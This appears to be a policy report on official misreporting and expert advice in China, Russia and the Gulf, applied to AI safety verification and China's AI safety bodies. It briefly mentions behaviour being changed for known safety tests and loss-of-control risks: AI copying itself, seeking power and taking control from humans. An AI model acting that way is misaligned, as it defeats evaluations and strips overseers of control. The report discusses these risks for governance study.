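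A high ratio doesn't prove that anyone lied. People who die at home without a test may never enter the official count, and a poor country will have more of them. But Russia and Belarus have long registered nearly all deaths, so poverty can't explain much of their gap. A foreign government that relied only on the Russian agency behind the official count would have been misled, even though Russia's statistics agency was publishing monthly death totals that showed the count was too low.

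These comparisons leave out countries that publish too little data, often including China. After China dropped its strict controls in December 2022, its government reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals over roughly five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used obituaries from three Chinese universities and data on internet searches to estimate about 1.9 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December and January, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. University staff are not typical of the country's population, but even the low end is more than ten times the official figure. Part of the difference arises because the official figure counted only deaths in hospitals.

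### What made reporting more honest

The air monitors are the clearest success. Automation meant that local officials no longer recorded the readings, but people could still change the air that reached the sensors. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors' air intakes. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi, a group led by the head of the local environmental bureau interfered with six stations about a hundred times, and a court convicted 16 people in 2018. These cases also show that cheating had become harder, because officials who could once write down false numbers now had to break into a monitoring station, which left evidence.

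Outside groups can improve compliance with disclosure rules even in an autocracy. Sarah Anderson, Mark Buntaine and colleagues (2019) worked with a Chinese environmental organisation that rated cities on whether they disclosed pollution information as Beijing required. The researchers randomly chose additional cities to rate. Those cities complied better within a year, and the improvement lasted into a second year as the ratings continued. The ratings didn't seem to attract more attention from the public or the media, so they probably worked by making it easier for the central government to see which cities were disobeying. A group that exposed something Beijing wanted to keep quiet could expect a less favourable response from the government. Cities that disclose information on time can also still publish false figures.

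Local officials in China are more likely to answer a request for help if the writer threatens to complain to their superiors. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request on the websites of 2,103 Chinese counties. It came from a fictional man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, and asked how to get a state benefit for poor families. In the basic version, 32% of counties replied. Adding a threat to report the problem to higher officials raised the rate by 8 percentage points, and hinting at collective action raised it by 10. When the man said he was a loyal, long-standing Communist Party member, the rate was only 4 points higher, which could have been chance.

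This experiment measures the pressure on officials and only indirectly its effect on information, because replying about a benefit is not the same as reporting honestly. Even with the threat of a complaint, about 60% of counties didn't answer. The result also seems at first to conflict with the evidence from J. Prefecture, where officials had little to fear from complaints they could leave out of their reports. Perhaps county officials respond because they can't tell which complaints will get through.

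Publicity seems to make complaints more effective. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) describes a nationwide trial in which volunteers appealed to Chinese regulators about firms that had broken pollution limits. Public appeals on social media reduced violations far more than private ones did. But the 2025 study of Chinese prefectures found that social media can either reduce or increase the misreporting of local GDP, depending on how engaged citizens are.

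Nearly all these measures raise the chance that someone discovers the truth, which is q in the last section's inequality. The death ceilings instead raised what officials lost by reporting deaths, and the reported figures began to cluster at the limit.

### Would a democracy do better?

Officials in democracies manipulate numbers too, often for the same reasons. Until 2011, teachers in New York State graded their own pupils' final school exams. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass mark. The pattern looks much like the one below China's death ceilings. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that the state might have undercounted COVID-19 nursing home deaths by as much as 50%, largely because it had left out residents who died in hospital.

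American cities also pollute less when they know the air is being measured. Many federal air monitors operated only one day in six, on a public schedule, and Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air was slightly dirtier on the other five days. The readings therefore understated average pollution without anyone having to falsify them. An AI laboratory that knows the date and content of a safety test could similarly change its behavior for the test.

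Governments have also misreported national statistics. Chan and colleagues cite Greece, which said its public debt was 115% of GDP at the end of 2009 and later raised the figure to 127% and then 145%. They also cite Argentina, which claimed inflation of around 10% in 2011 when independent estimates were 25% or more. In their own data, overstating growth by 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government. They found this pattern only in democracies, where voters' support decides who governs.

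Isolating the effect of regime type would require comparing countries with different regimes that are equally rich and equally good at keeping records, which can't be done within China. The cities in the pollution study all had the same political system, but the poorer ones hid more, so regime type can't explain that difference. Across countries, Martinez's controls for statistical capacity are probably the best evidence that regime type matters in its own right. Institutions other than elections also matter. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024), a study of 195 countries from 2013 to 2019, found more manipulation in decentralised countries and less in those with more open economies.

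Pandemic death counts show how easily the effects of regime type can be confused with those of state capacity. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official COVID-19 count, and the Indian government rejected the estimate. That ratio is worse than Russia's. Whether India is a democracy is disputed, but many deaths there are also never registered or are recorded without a medical cause. Peru is a clearer case of a democracy with weak records. In May 2021 its government accepted an expert review and raised its official COVID-19 death toll from about 69,000 to 180,000.

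Democracies seem to have a more reliable advantage in correcting false numbers than in avoiding them. New York changed its grading rules after the researchers' early findings appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the attorney general who criticised the state's nursing home figures was independently elected. In Greece, however, prosecutors spent years pursuing Andreas Georgiou, the statistician who corrected the deficit figures, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended prison sentence.

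### From local officials to AI laboratories

The 35% figure appears in both the pollution and the growth studies by coincidence. One describes particles in the air of Chinese cities, and the other describes growth rates in autocracies relative to democracies. A negotiator can't use either to decide how much to discount a Chinese laboratory's safety score.

The statistical methods won't transfer easily to AI safety either. Five laboratories that each published two safety results a year would take 65 years to produce as many results as the pollution study had stations. Most dangerous AI capabilities also lack agreed units of measurement, unlike particles and deaths. Above all, researchers could measure these distortions because they had an independent record. An accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace that outsiders can find, so distortions there could be larger than any in these studies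 and nobody could show it.

Closer attention from Beijing should help. China has nearly 2,900 counties but only a few frontier AI laboratories, so Beijing could put an inspector in each laboratory. The inspectors' reliability would depend largely on who controls their careers. J. Prefecture's propaganda chief owed promotion to the local leaders accused in the complaints. Pan and Chen mention a handful of Chinese agencies, such as customs, whose local offices answer mainly to the agency's next level up. An AI inspectorate organised that way would have less reason to protect a city's favourite company. It would still need staff who could understand what engineers showed them.

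Pan told Stanford News that even with automated monitoring, "there is still someone writing a report to summarize findings". A minister may see only a two-page summary of a safety evaluation that ran thousands of tests.

Firms are a closer comparison to AI companies than county governments are. In another study, summarised in NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, Fisman and Wang found that workers at companies with politically connected executives died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. Regulators recorded fewer major safety violations at the connected companies in years without a fatal accident, but the difference disappeared in years with one. Connections apparently kept inspectors away until somebody died, which suggests that near misses at a well-connected AI company may go unreported. Executives often left after a fatal accident, but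 19 of the 26 whom the researchers traced found senior jobs elsewhere. The connected companies' safety disadvantage was smaller in provinces that tied officials' promotions to safety targets.

Distortions may also be larger than evidence from routine reporting suggests when the leader has staked personal prestige on a project. In 1958, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, frightened local officials invented record harvests, and each level above them exaggerated further. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that reported grain output was 50% above the real figure. The government exported grain based on those reports, and about 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

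## What do rulers do with expert advice?

Rulers who can't trust their own officials often turn to outside experts. A professor or consultant doesn't run a county or have a provincial superior to impress, so they should have less to hide. In *Adviser to the King*, the political scientist Calvert Jones (2019) tested this idea in the Gulf monarchies, using nineteen months of fieldwork, visits to palace events and more than 65 interviews with advisers. Saudis have nicknamed one of their ministries the "Ministry of McKinsey" after the American consulting firm.

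### Foreign consultants in the Gulf

The advice is usually good at first. An adviser in Bahrain described an early McKinsey report on the country's schools as thorough and very embarrassing. Another expert found that the longer a project went on, the less the rulers seemed to know about their own country, because teachers and parents gave a different account. Jones explains in *All the King's Consultants* (2019) that rulers' lieutenants had often shielded them from such problems.

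Consultants become less candid once they have something to lose. A ruler can fire them without explanation, and foreigners can lose their visas too, as one curriculum expert in the Emirates did "in the public interest". Rival princes and ministers hire competing teams, so a replacement is always available. Few of the advisers Jones met said they had lied outright, although one former consultant in Abu Dhabi admitted making up some performance indicators. More often they stated a doubt once and didn't defend it, or hid a worrying trend in cheerful slides. The propaganda office in J. Prefecture also distorted its reports mainly by leaving things out.

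The rulers then become overconfident. An adviser in the Emirates had planned to reform every school in seven years. When he returned from holiday, the education minister had cut this to five, and within two days the ruler of Dubai had cut it to three. The adviser went along with it. When another expert warned an audience of senior figures that no other country had reformed its schools without a long commitment, they replied, "Excellent! Then we will be the first."

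When a reform disappoints, rulers tend to blame the particular experts they hired. An adviser from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recalled that Qatar's school changes were called "the RAND reform" as soon as they went wrong, though the emir had chosen them. The next team often starts again because few institutions record what went wrong. In Bahrain, PricewaterhouseCoopers replaced McKinsey and made some of the same recommendations.

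Most of this evidence concerns schools, and the interviewees had reason to portray themselves as honest people whom rulers ignored. Consultants in democracies also soften bad news for clients who might renew a contract. Jones thinks arbitrary dismissal and weak institutional review make the problem worse in autocracies, but the study has no democratic comparison group. If the pattern carries over to AI, a foreign company that tests models for a Gulf government will probably write its frankest report early, before it has a long relationship to protect.

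### Do experts make a government more popular?

Gulf rulers also hire experts for appearances. One of the seven Emirati monarchs told Jones that hiring experts shows citizens their rulers take problems seriously. Jones tested this in three experiments at Kuwaiti universities, in which students read invented news stories about a government reform. The stories differed little except in what they said about the experts.

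| Participants | What the story said about experts | Average support for the reform (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 281 women | No experts mentioned | 0.67 |
| | International experts | 0.63 |
| 200 women | American experts | 0.63 |
| | Kuwaiti experts | 0.71 |
| | Chinese experts | 0.71 |
| 167 men | Experts who arrived yesterday | 0.49 |
| | Experts who had lived in Kuwait for ten years | 0.71 |

In the first experiment, reading about experts lowered students' support for reform by about 5 percentage points, after adjusting for the type of reform. The gap was 8 points when students were asked again after reading that a similar project had failed in the Emirates. Patriotism also fell slightly, from 0.99 to 0.96. Yet the students who had read about experts expected Kuwait, which has never won a Nobel Prize, to win an average of 9.8 over the next decade, compared with 6.4 among the other students.

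Chinese experts did as well as Kuwaiti ones and inspired more confidence that the reform would succeed, so foreignness doesn't explain the results. Jones suspects that Kuwaitis have seen too many failed projects with Western advisers. In the third experiment, students much preferred experts who had stayed for ten years, but an adviser who stays that long has had plenty of time to learn to keep quiet.

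Students' reactions to imaginary reforms suggest that a Gulf government would gain little at home by hiring famous AI safety experts for show. Hiring them might still impress foreign investors, or the American officials who decide on chip exports. The students' reactions don't measure how much popularity a ruler loses by hiring a real team of consultants.

### Economists on the Yangtze

China's rulers made much better use of foreign advice in the 1980s. In September 1985, Premier Zhao Ziyang's government put Chinese officials and foreign economists on the cruise ship *Bashan* for a week. The American Nobel laureate James Tobin looked at China's figures and told the officials to get inflation below 7%. The Hungarian economist János Kornai recommended letting markets coordinate firms while the state managed the economy as a whole.

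Kornai's idea helped Chinese reformers who no longer wanted a planned economy but were uneasy about uncontrolled markets. It eventually became an official goal, as Batson (2017) recounts in *The lasting influence of “Kornai fever” in China*. Kornai found it strange that China had listened to him when Hungary, his own much smaller country, mostly hadn't.

In *Unlikely Partners*, the historian Julian Gewirtz argues that without Western economists China would not have reformed "as quickly, innovatively, and successfully" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *Julian Gewirtz on Unlikely Partners*). That is hard to prove, because Chinese economists were already studying reforms in Eastern Europe. Gewirtz's explanation of why China's leaders listened is more useful here. In Asia Society's *How Western Economists Contributed to China's Economic Miracle*, he describes Zhao Ziyang as a leader who admitted he had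 no model in mind, demanded the best ideas available and protected experts who got into trouble. Economists from socialist countries were especially influential because they understood central planning and could explain themselves in Marxist terms.

The visitors also had safe jobs elsewhere. Kornai and Tobin went home after a week, whereas Gulf consultants stay long enough to start worrying about their contracts. Zhao's Chinese advisers were at greater risk. After Zhao opposed the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in 1989, party leaders put him under house arrest and held his contacts with foreign economists against him. One of his closest aides, Bao Tong, spent seven years in prison. The advisers' safety had depended on Zhao keeping his job, though much of their programme survived.

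### Soviet physicists and missile defence

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and about what governments should do. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that one such American community developed the idea of nuclear arms control, which then spread to the Soviet Union. Much of the contact between American and Soviet scientists took place at the Pugwash Conferences, where they met from 1957 on to discuss nuclear weapons.

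American scientists used these meetings to argue against missile defences. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, they said, its rival would build more to overwhelm the defence. Each side would also be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened counterattack. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after several informal meetings. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credits him and the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government, which signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

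In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a long review of the evidence, finds his case plausible but weakly supported on the crucial point. The scientists knew the right people, but there is hardly any record of them appealing directly to Soviet leaders. Those leaders already wanted an arms control agreement, and they may have concluded that missile defence didn't work, in which case they lost little by giving it up. The review rates this explanation about as likely as the one that the scientists' warnings were decisive.

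The evidence from the 1980s is better, though much of it comes from people who took part. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons and became close to Mikhail Gorbachev. When President Ronald Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in 1983, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), the committee's studies recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy of the shield. Sagdeev led several of those studies.

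The advice also suited a government that was running out of money. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few sparse accounts of the economic constraints on it. Their complaint has some merit, but a leader who is short of money still has to decide which weapons to give up.

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was more outspoken. After he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the Politburo exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* recounts that the authorities repeatedly force-fed him there and that he had three heart attacks. Gorbachev let him return in time for a Moscow forum in February 1987, where Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should drop American limits on missile defence as a condition for deep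 nuclear cuts. Velikhov and Sagdeev had already told Gorbachev the same in private, but von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, think that Sakharov's public argument, which nobody effectively rebutted, helped persuade the Politburo.

In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista finds that the political changes after 1989 left arms control advocates freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted. Under the old system, they had needed to convince only a few people.

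### Whom Chinese officials consult

Chinese policymakers now consult extensively. Scholars lecture the Politburo at regular study sessions, and organisers vet the lectures in advance. Think tanks such as the State Council's Development Research Center write internal reports, and ministries send drafts to other agencies, companies and selected academics. The public can comment on many draft laws, but usually only after the main choices have been made.

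A survey of think tanks by Xufeng Zhu, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, found that semi-official ones influence policy through their administrative links to government, while independent ones rely more on personal ties. Zhu (2013) later argued that the role of experts depends on how technical a question is and on whether those who would lose from a change are part of the government deciding on it. By that reasoning, officials would be expected to welcome outside advice on how to test an AI model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, but to be less keen on advice to take AI licensing away from their own ministry.

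Think tanks have their own reasons to be agreeable. They count the handwritten comments that leaders add to their reports, and a report that annoys a leader is unlikely to earn a friendly comment. This practice rewards think tanks for guessing what leaders already want to know about.

Consultation can still produce blunt advice. In 2005 the Development Research Center called China's health reforms "basically unsuccessful". The government then commissioned rival proposals from at least six institutions, including Peking University, the World Bank and McKinsey, and received about 35,000 public comments on a draft in 2008. The plan it adopted in 2009 combined the approaches of competing ministries, each of which had found experts to support its own.

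An agency that has already chosen its answer can use a large panel to endorse it. In the late 1980s the ministry that wanted to build the Three Gorges Dam organised a review by 412 experts, and all but nine signed the conclusions. Experts with access to rulers can also give bad advice. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced China's one-child policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist whose computer projections showed the population passing four billion within a century. Social scientists who preferred a gentler policy lacked his computers and prestige.

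Political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren (2011) call the wider practice "authoritarian deliberation", in which rulers let people argue about a decision without giving them the power to make it. In 2005 the township of Zeguo invited about 235 randomly chosen residents to discuss 30 possible building projects, with experts there to answer questions. Its budget covered less than a third of their total cost, and it built the projects the residents ranked highest. Baogang He and Warren think such exercises could either strengthen authoritarian rule or gradually weaken it.

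The limits depend mostly on the subject. Rory Truex found that deputies in China's national legislature reflect their constituents' views on everyday matters but stay silent on political reform. In a separate experiment, Truex (2017) told some Chinese internet users about official websites for commenting on draft laws. This improved opinions of the government only among less educated people without political connections and, as in Kuwait, did not impress the people best placed to judge the consultation.

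### Economists and generals in Russia

Russia's leaders listen to economists more than their reputation suggests. In December 2014, as the rouble collapsed, the central bank raised its main interest rate from 10.5% to 17% overnight. This hurt many powerful businesses, but Putin stood by the bank. The government has also commissioned ambitious long-term plans. More than a thousand experts worked on one of them, which the government published in 2012 and then largely set aside.

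Economists' influence does not extend to foreign policy. In 2016 the former finance minister Alexei Kudrin suggested that Russia reduce geopolitical tensions to help its economy. Putin replied that he would not bargain over sovereignty, according to the newspaper *Vedomosti*. In early February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok warned in a Russian military weekly that an invasion would bring no quick victory. He was right, but he was not among the people Putin was consulting.

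Formal consultative bodies don't always help. Velikhov became the first chairman of the Civic Chamber, which the Kremlin set up to connect citizens with officials. In his memoir he retold a joke in which a lawyer assures a man that he has every right to do something, but says no when the man asks whether he can do it. Krizsán and Fekete's *How Policy Advisors Construct Legitimacy in Challenging Times* describes experts in Hungary, where democracy has eroded, who have little access to policymaking, and others whose closeness to the government damages their credibility.

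### When advice is candid and used

Rulers are more likely to heed expert advice when a bad decision would hurt them personally and they have not yet announced what they will do. Zhao had to control inflation to keep his job, and Gorbachev needed a cheaper foreign policy. Oil wealth protects Gulf rulers from their mistakes, and Jones suspects that poorer autocrats are less prone to magical thinking. But a large personal stake does not help once the ruler is committed. Putin had more at stake in the invasion of Ukraine than in any decision about interest rates. Democratic leaders who are committed to a policy react to advice in much the same way. In February 2003 the US Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, said that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops, and the Pentagon's leaders publicly dismissed the estimate.

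Experts can also give advice more safely on questions that don't threaten the ruler's power. Those questions can still be secret, since Soviet scientists had a say on nuclear weapons, which were among the country's most secret subjects. An expert who warns that an AI model might escape its developers' control isn't questioning the Communist Party's right to rule, but one who warns about the model that runs the party's censorship system comes closer to doing so.

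Competition between advisers can help a ruler find either welcome advice or useful criticism. Suppose a reform needs seven years, and each adviser has a 20% chance of saying it will take three. A ruler who wants to hear "three" has a 20% chance of hearing it from a single adviser, but a 67% chance of hearing it from at least one of five (1 − 0.8⁵). The chance is also 67% for a ruler who wants to know about a hidden flaw, if each of the five has a 20% chance of pointing it out. China's health planners compared several proposals before choosing, whereas Gulf consultants knew that a client they disappointed could replace them with a more agreeable rival. The calculation assumes that advisers reach their conclusions independently, which is unlikely if they all want the same contract.

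In most of the successful cases, the experts had secure careers. Soviet academicians held their titles for life, and Sakharov kept his even in exile. But security alone doesn't give experts influence, and Sakharov had little until Gorbachev brought him back. Chinese economists now have little security. Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disappeared from public view in 2024, reportedly after criticising Xi in a private chat group. Democracies punish advisers too, but usually less severely. In 2009 the British government sacked David Nutt, its chief adviser on illegal drugs, for publicly disagreeing with its policy. He kept his university chair and founded a rival committee within months.

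### When an expert speaks abroad

Foreigners who hear an expert from a nondemocratic state need to know whether the expert is expressing a personal belief, an opinion the state permits or government policy. This can be hard to tell, as it was with Velikhov. In Copenhagen in 1985, he proposed that private scientists set up a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, and said they needed nobody's permission. The following May, in Moscow, he spent a weekend seeking official approval before signing an agreement to do it. The Americans' recollections of Copenhagen differ. In the 2026 account by von Hippel and colleagues, the proposal was Velikhov's own, but in the 2025 account by von Hippel and colleagues, he reported that the Soviet government was willing. Several Politburo members strongly opposed the plan when they discussed it.

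The Americans learned more from the weekend's delay than from the speech. Negotiators can use the same method by asking a visiting expert for something only the government can grant, such as access to a test result, and seeing whether an answer comes back.

An expert who departs from the official line at some personal risk is probably sincere. In December 2024 the Chinese economist Gao Shanwen told an audience in Washington that China's true growth rate might recently have been about 2%, compared with an official figure of close to 5%. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Xi was angry and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public. Gao's estimate may be wrong, but it was clearly not government policy. Open disagreement within a delegation is useful for the same reason. At a Pugwash meeting in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and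 a military official argued against them, so the Americans could see that the Soviet government had not settled the question.

If every member of a delegation repeats the same sentence, it is probably an approved position, though some of them may believe it. Officials can also withdraw approval. Russia arrested three hypersonics researchers from one Novosibirsk institute for treason in 2022 and 2023, partly over work they had presented abroad. Colleagues protested that the institute had checked the material for secrets beforehand, but in 2024 courts sentenced two of them to 14 and 15 years in prison. A scientist who has seen this may refuse to discuss even a harmless safety test with foreigners.

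Sincere experts can also be badly informed about their own government. Andrey Kortunov ran a Moscow think tank that the foreign ministry had helped to found when Russia invaded Ukraine. He said afterward that he was shocked, because he had long thought an invasion implausible. Western colleagues who had believed his earlier assurances were right that he was honest, but they overestimated his access to the government's thinking.

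Experts also bring information home to their governments. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) quotes a 1972 Soviet memorandum that described Pugwash as valuable because its participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for arms control. If a foreign scientist explains a dangerous AI failure to a Chinese colleague, that colleague may therefore tell an official who would never have heard about it from a Chinese laboratory. But Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet scientists had.

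## Who produces AI safety expertise in China, Russia and the Gulf, and who listens?

Most of the Chinese experts foreigners meet at AI safety conferences work for a handful of institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. The most eminent is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans were creating a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*).

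Yao doesn't seem to have suffered for such remarks, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. The economist Gao Shanwen, by contrast, reportedly lost permission to speak in public after doubting China's growth figures. Predicting human extinction is apparently safer in China than questioning economic data, perhaps because the prediction doesn't yet implicate any Chinese official. An expert who published a damning test of a state-backed company's best model might be tolerated less.

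### The main Chinese producers

Singer and colleagues describe the leading institutions as of 2025, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes them a year later.

| Producer | Money and control | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University's institutes | State university whose leaders are party officials | Policy proposals, safety benchmarks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed, with commercial activities | Its own AI models, testing tools, a framework for managing frontier risks |
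| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city | Open models, evaluations |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | City-level institute led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Tests for extreme risks, including loss of control |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Part of the industry ministry | Benchmarks, test results, policy reports |
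| TC260 | National standards committee under the internet regulator | Technical standards, the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing that says it takes no government money | Newsletter, annual reports, ratings of models' risks |
| Company teams | Investors and customers, and sometimes the state as a shareholder | Technical papers, reports on their own models |

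So most of the money comes from governments or from companies that sell AI. It is harder to establish how much each body spends on safety rather than on building models or writing policy.

Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the most technical skill. A thorough evaluation may require earlier versions of the model, records of its internal activity, and a sense of how safety training changed its other abilities. People who train large models gain this access and knowledge, and the laboratory has trained several. Its testing platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of benchmarks and lets researchers compare one generation of models with the next.

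But the laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might test, as if Google DeepMind checked OpenAI's models for the American government. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one.

CAICT has a different conflict of interest, because it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose job includes helping Chinese technology companies grow. The ministry also guides an alliance of AI companies. According to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, those at the alliance's February 2026 meeting in Beijing included a senior ministry official, a former vice-minister who chairs one of the alliance's committees, and CAICT's president. The ministry, CAICT and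 the companies whose models it tests know each other well, which makes it easier for CAICT to get models to test but more awkward to fail them.

CAICT has begun to pay greater attention to the more extreme risks. Its 58-page safety report from November 2025 put loss of control fairly low among its priorities, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. But a few months later CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

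TC260 writes China's technical standards for cybersecurity and much of AI. It is part of the national standards system, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, guides its AI safety work. Experts from companies and research institutes do much of the drafting. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in early 2026 and has since published a 90-page study of AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the study lists 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks, but also proposes ways for people to interrupt an agent.

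Much of what English-speaking readers know about all these bodies comes from Concordia AI, which also takes part in the work it covers. It wrote the frontier risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory and brings Chinese and Western experts together for track-two dialogues, which are talks between people who do not formally represent their governments. This role could tempt it to make Chinese safety work look better than it is, and it has to stay on good terms with Chinese officials. Still, its published work is not especially flattering. In May 2026, for example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that loss-of-control safety "stagnates".

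The companies know most about their own models, and some are hiring safety staff. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a new safety department. But Graylin found in Shanghai in July that the leading laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance with rules they already find burdensome. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, which gives more officials a reason to want good test results.

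### How China acquired an AI safety institute

In November 2023, Britain held an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park and invited China, over some objections. Britain and the United States announced there that they would set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test advanced models. A group of well-connected Chinese experts began to want one for China. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea.

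In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders put "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" among their goals for the next five years. They did not say that this meant creating an AI safety institute, but would-be institutes soon appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national network, but no official announcement followed for months. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that other countries' institutes had meanwhile formed an international network without China.

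The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Because it is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency, the government did not have to choose among the rival candidates. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an arm of the industry ministry, is also a member despite having little record in AI safety. It may be there to handle administration or to represent industry.

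CnAISDA was plainly meant for foreigners. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a centre at Tsinghua, introduced it abroad as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes and said it had government support. It is unclear which ministry gave that support, but Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency.

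The British institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and soon had more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues found no staff, research teams or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself. CnAISDA can speak abroad for Chinese experts, host meetings and advise the government. It doesn't test models, though several of its members do, and it can't order companies to do anything.

The British and American institutes can't stop a company from releasing a model either. Their advantage is that they employ testers and have voluntary agreements with the leading developers. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also shows that a democracy may do little to protect its experts. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations,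 according to Asia Society. In both countries, the people who know most about dangerous models have little authority over them. Newspapers did report the dispute in Washington, however, so outsiders know about it.

CnAISDA has become more active, but its form has changed little. It met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* said the new body still faced obstacles in turning ambition into influence. A year later it organised a closed-door workshop at the same conference for more than 70 people, including embassy officials and members of delegations from the United States, Britain, Singapore and India. Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the organisers' own account, says that Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing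 of frontier models. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have, a question CnAISDA has yet to settle for itself.

Asia Society suggests that the new US-China talks could push Beijing to concentrate model testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them real powers. Asia Society would welcome that result. CnAISDA's role in the incident channel, if any, is unknown.

### How loss of control reached official documents

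The creation of CnAISDA is a fairly clear case of expert influence. Its founders had publicly called for a Chinese institute before they set one up with official backing, although it was weaker than the foreign institutes they had in mind. It is harder to show that experts changed the state's views on AI. The best test case is loss of control, the danger that AI systems will act against people's wishes in ways nobody can stop.

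Chinese officials were talking about controlling AI before most of the country's experts were. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2021 an expert committee advising the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who later helped to found CnAISDA.

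From 2023, Chinese experts described the danger much more specifically, usually alongside foreigners. In May 2023 several signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In October Yao and other Chinese scientists met Western ones near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or try to increase its own power unduly.

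Six months later TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called the document's treatment of frontier risks "substantial".

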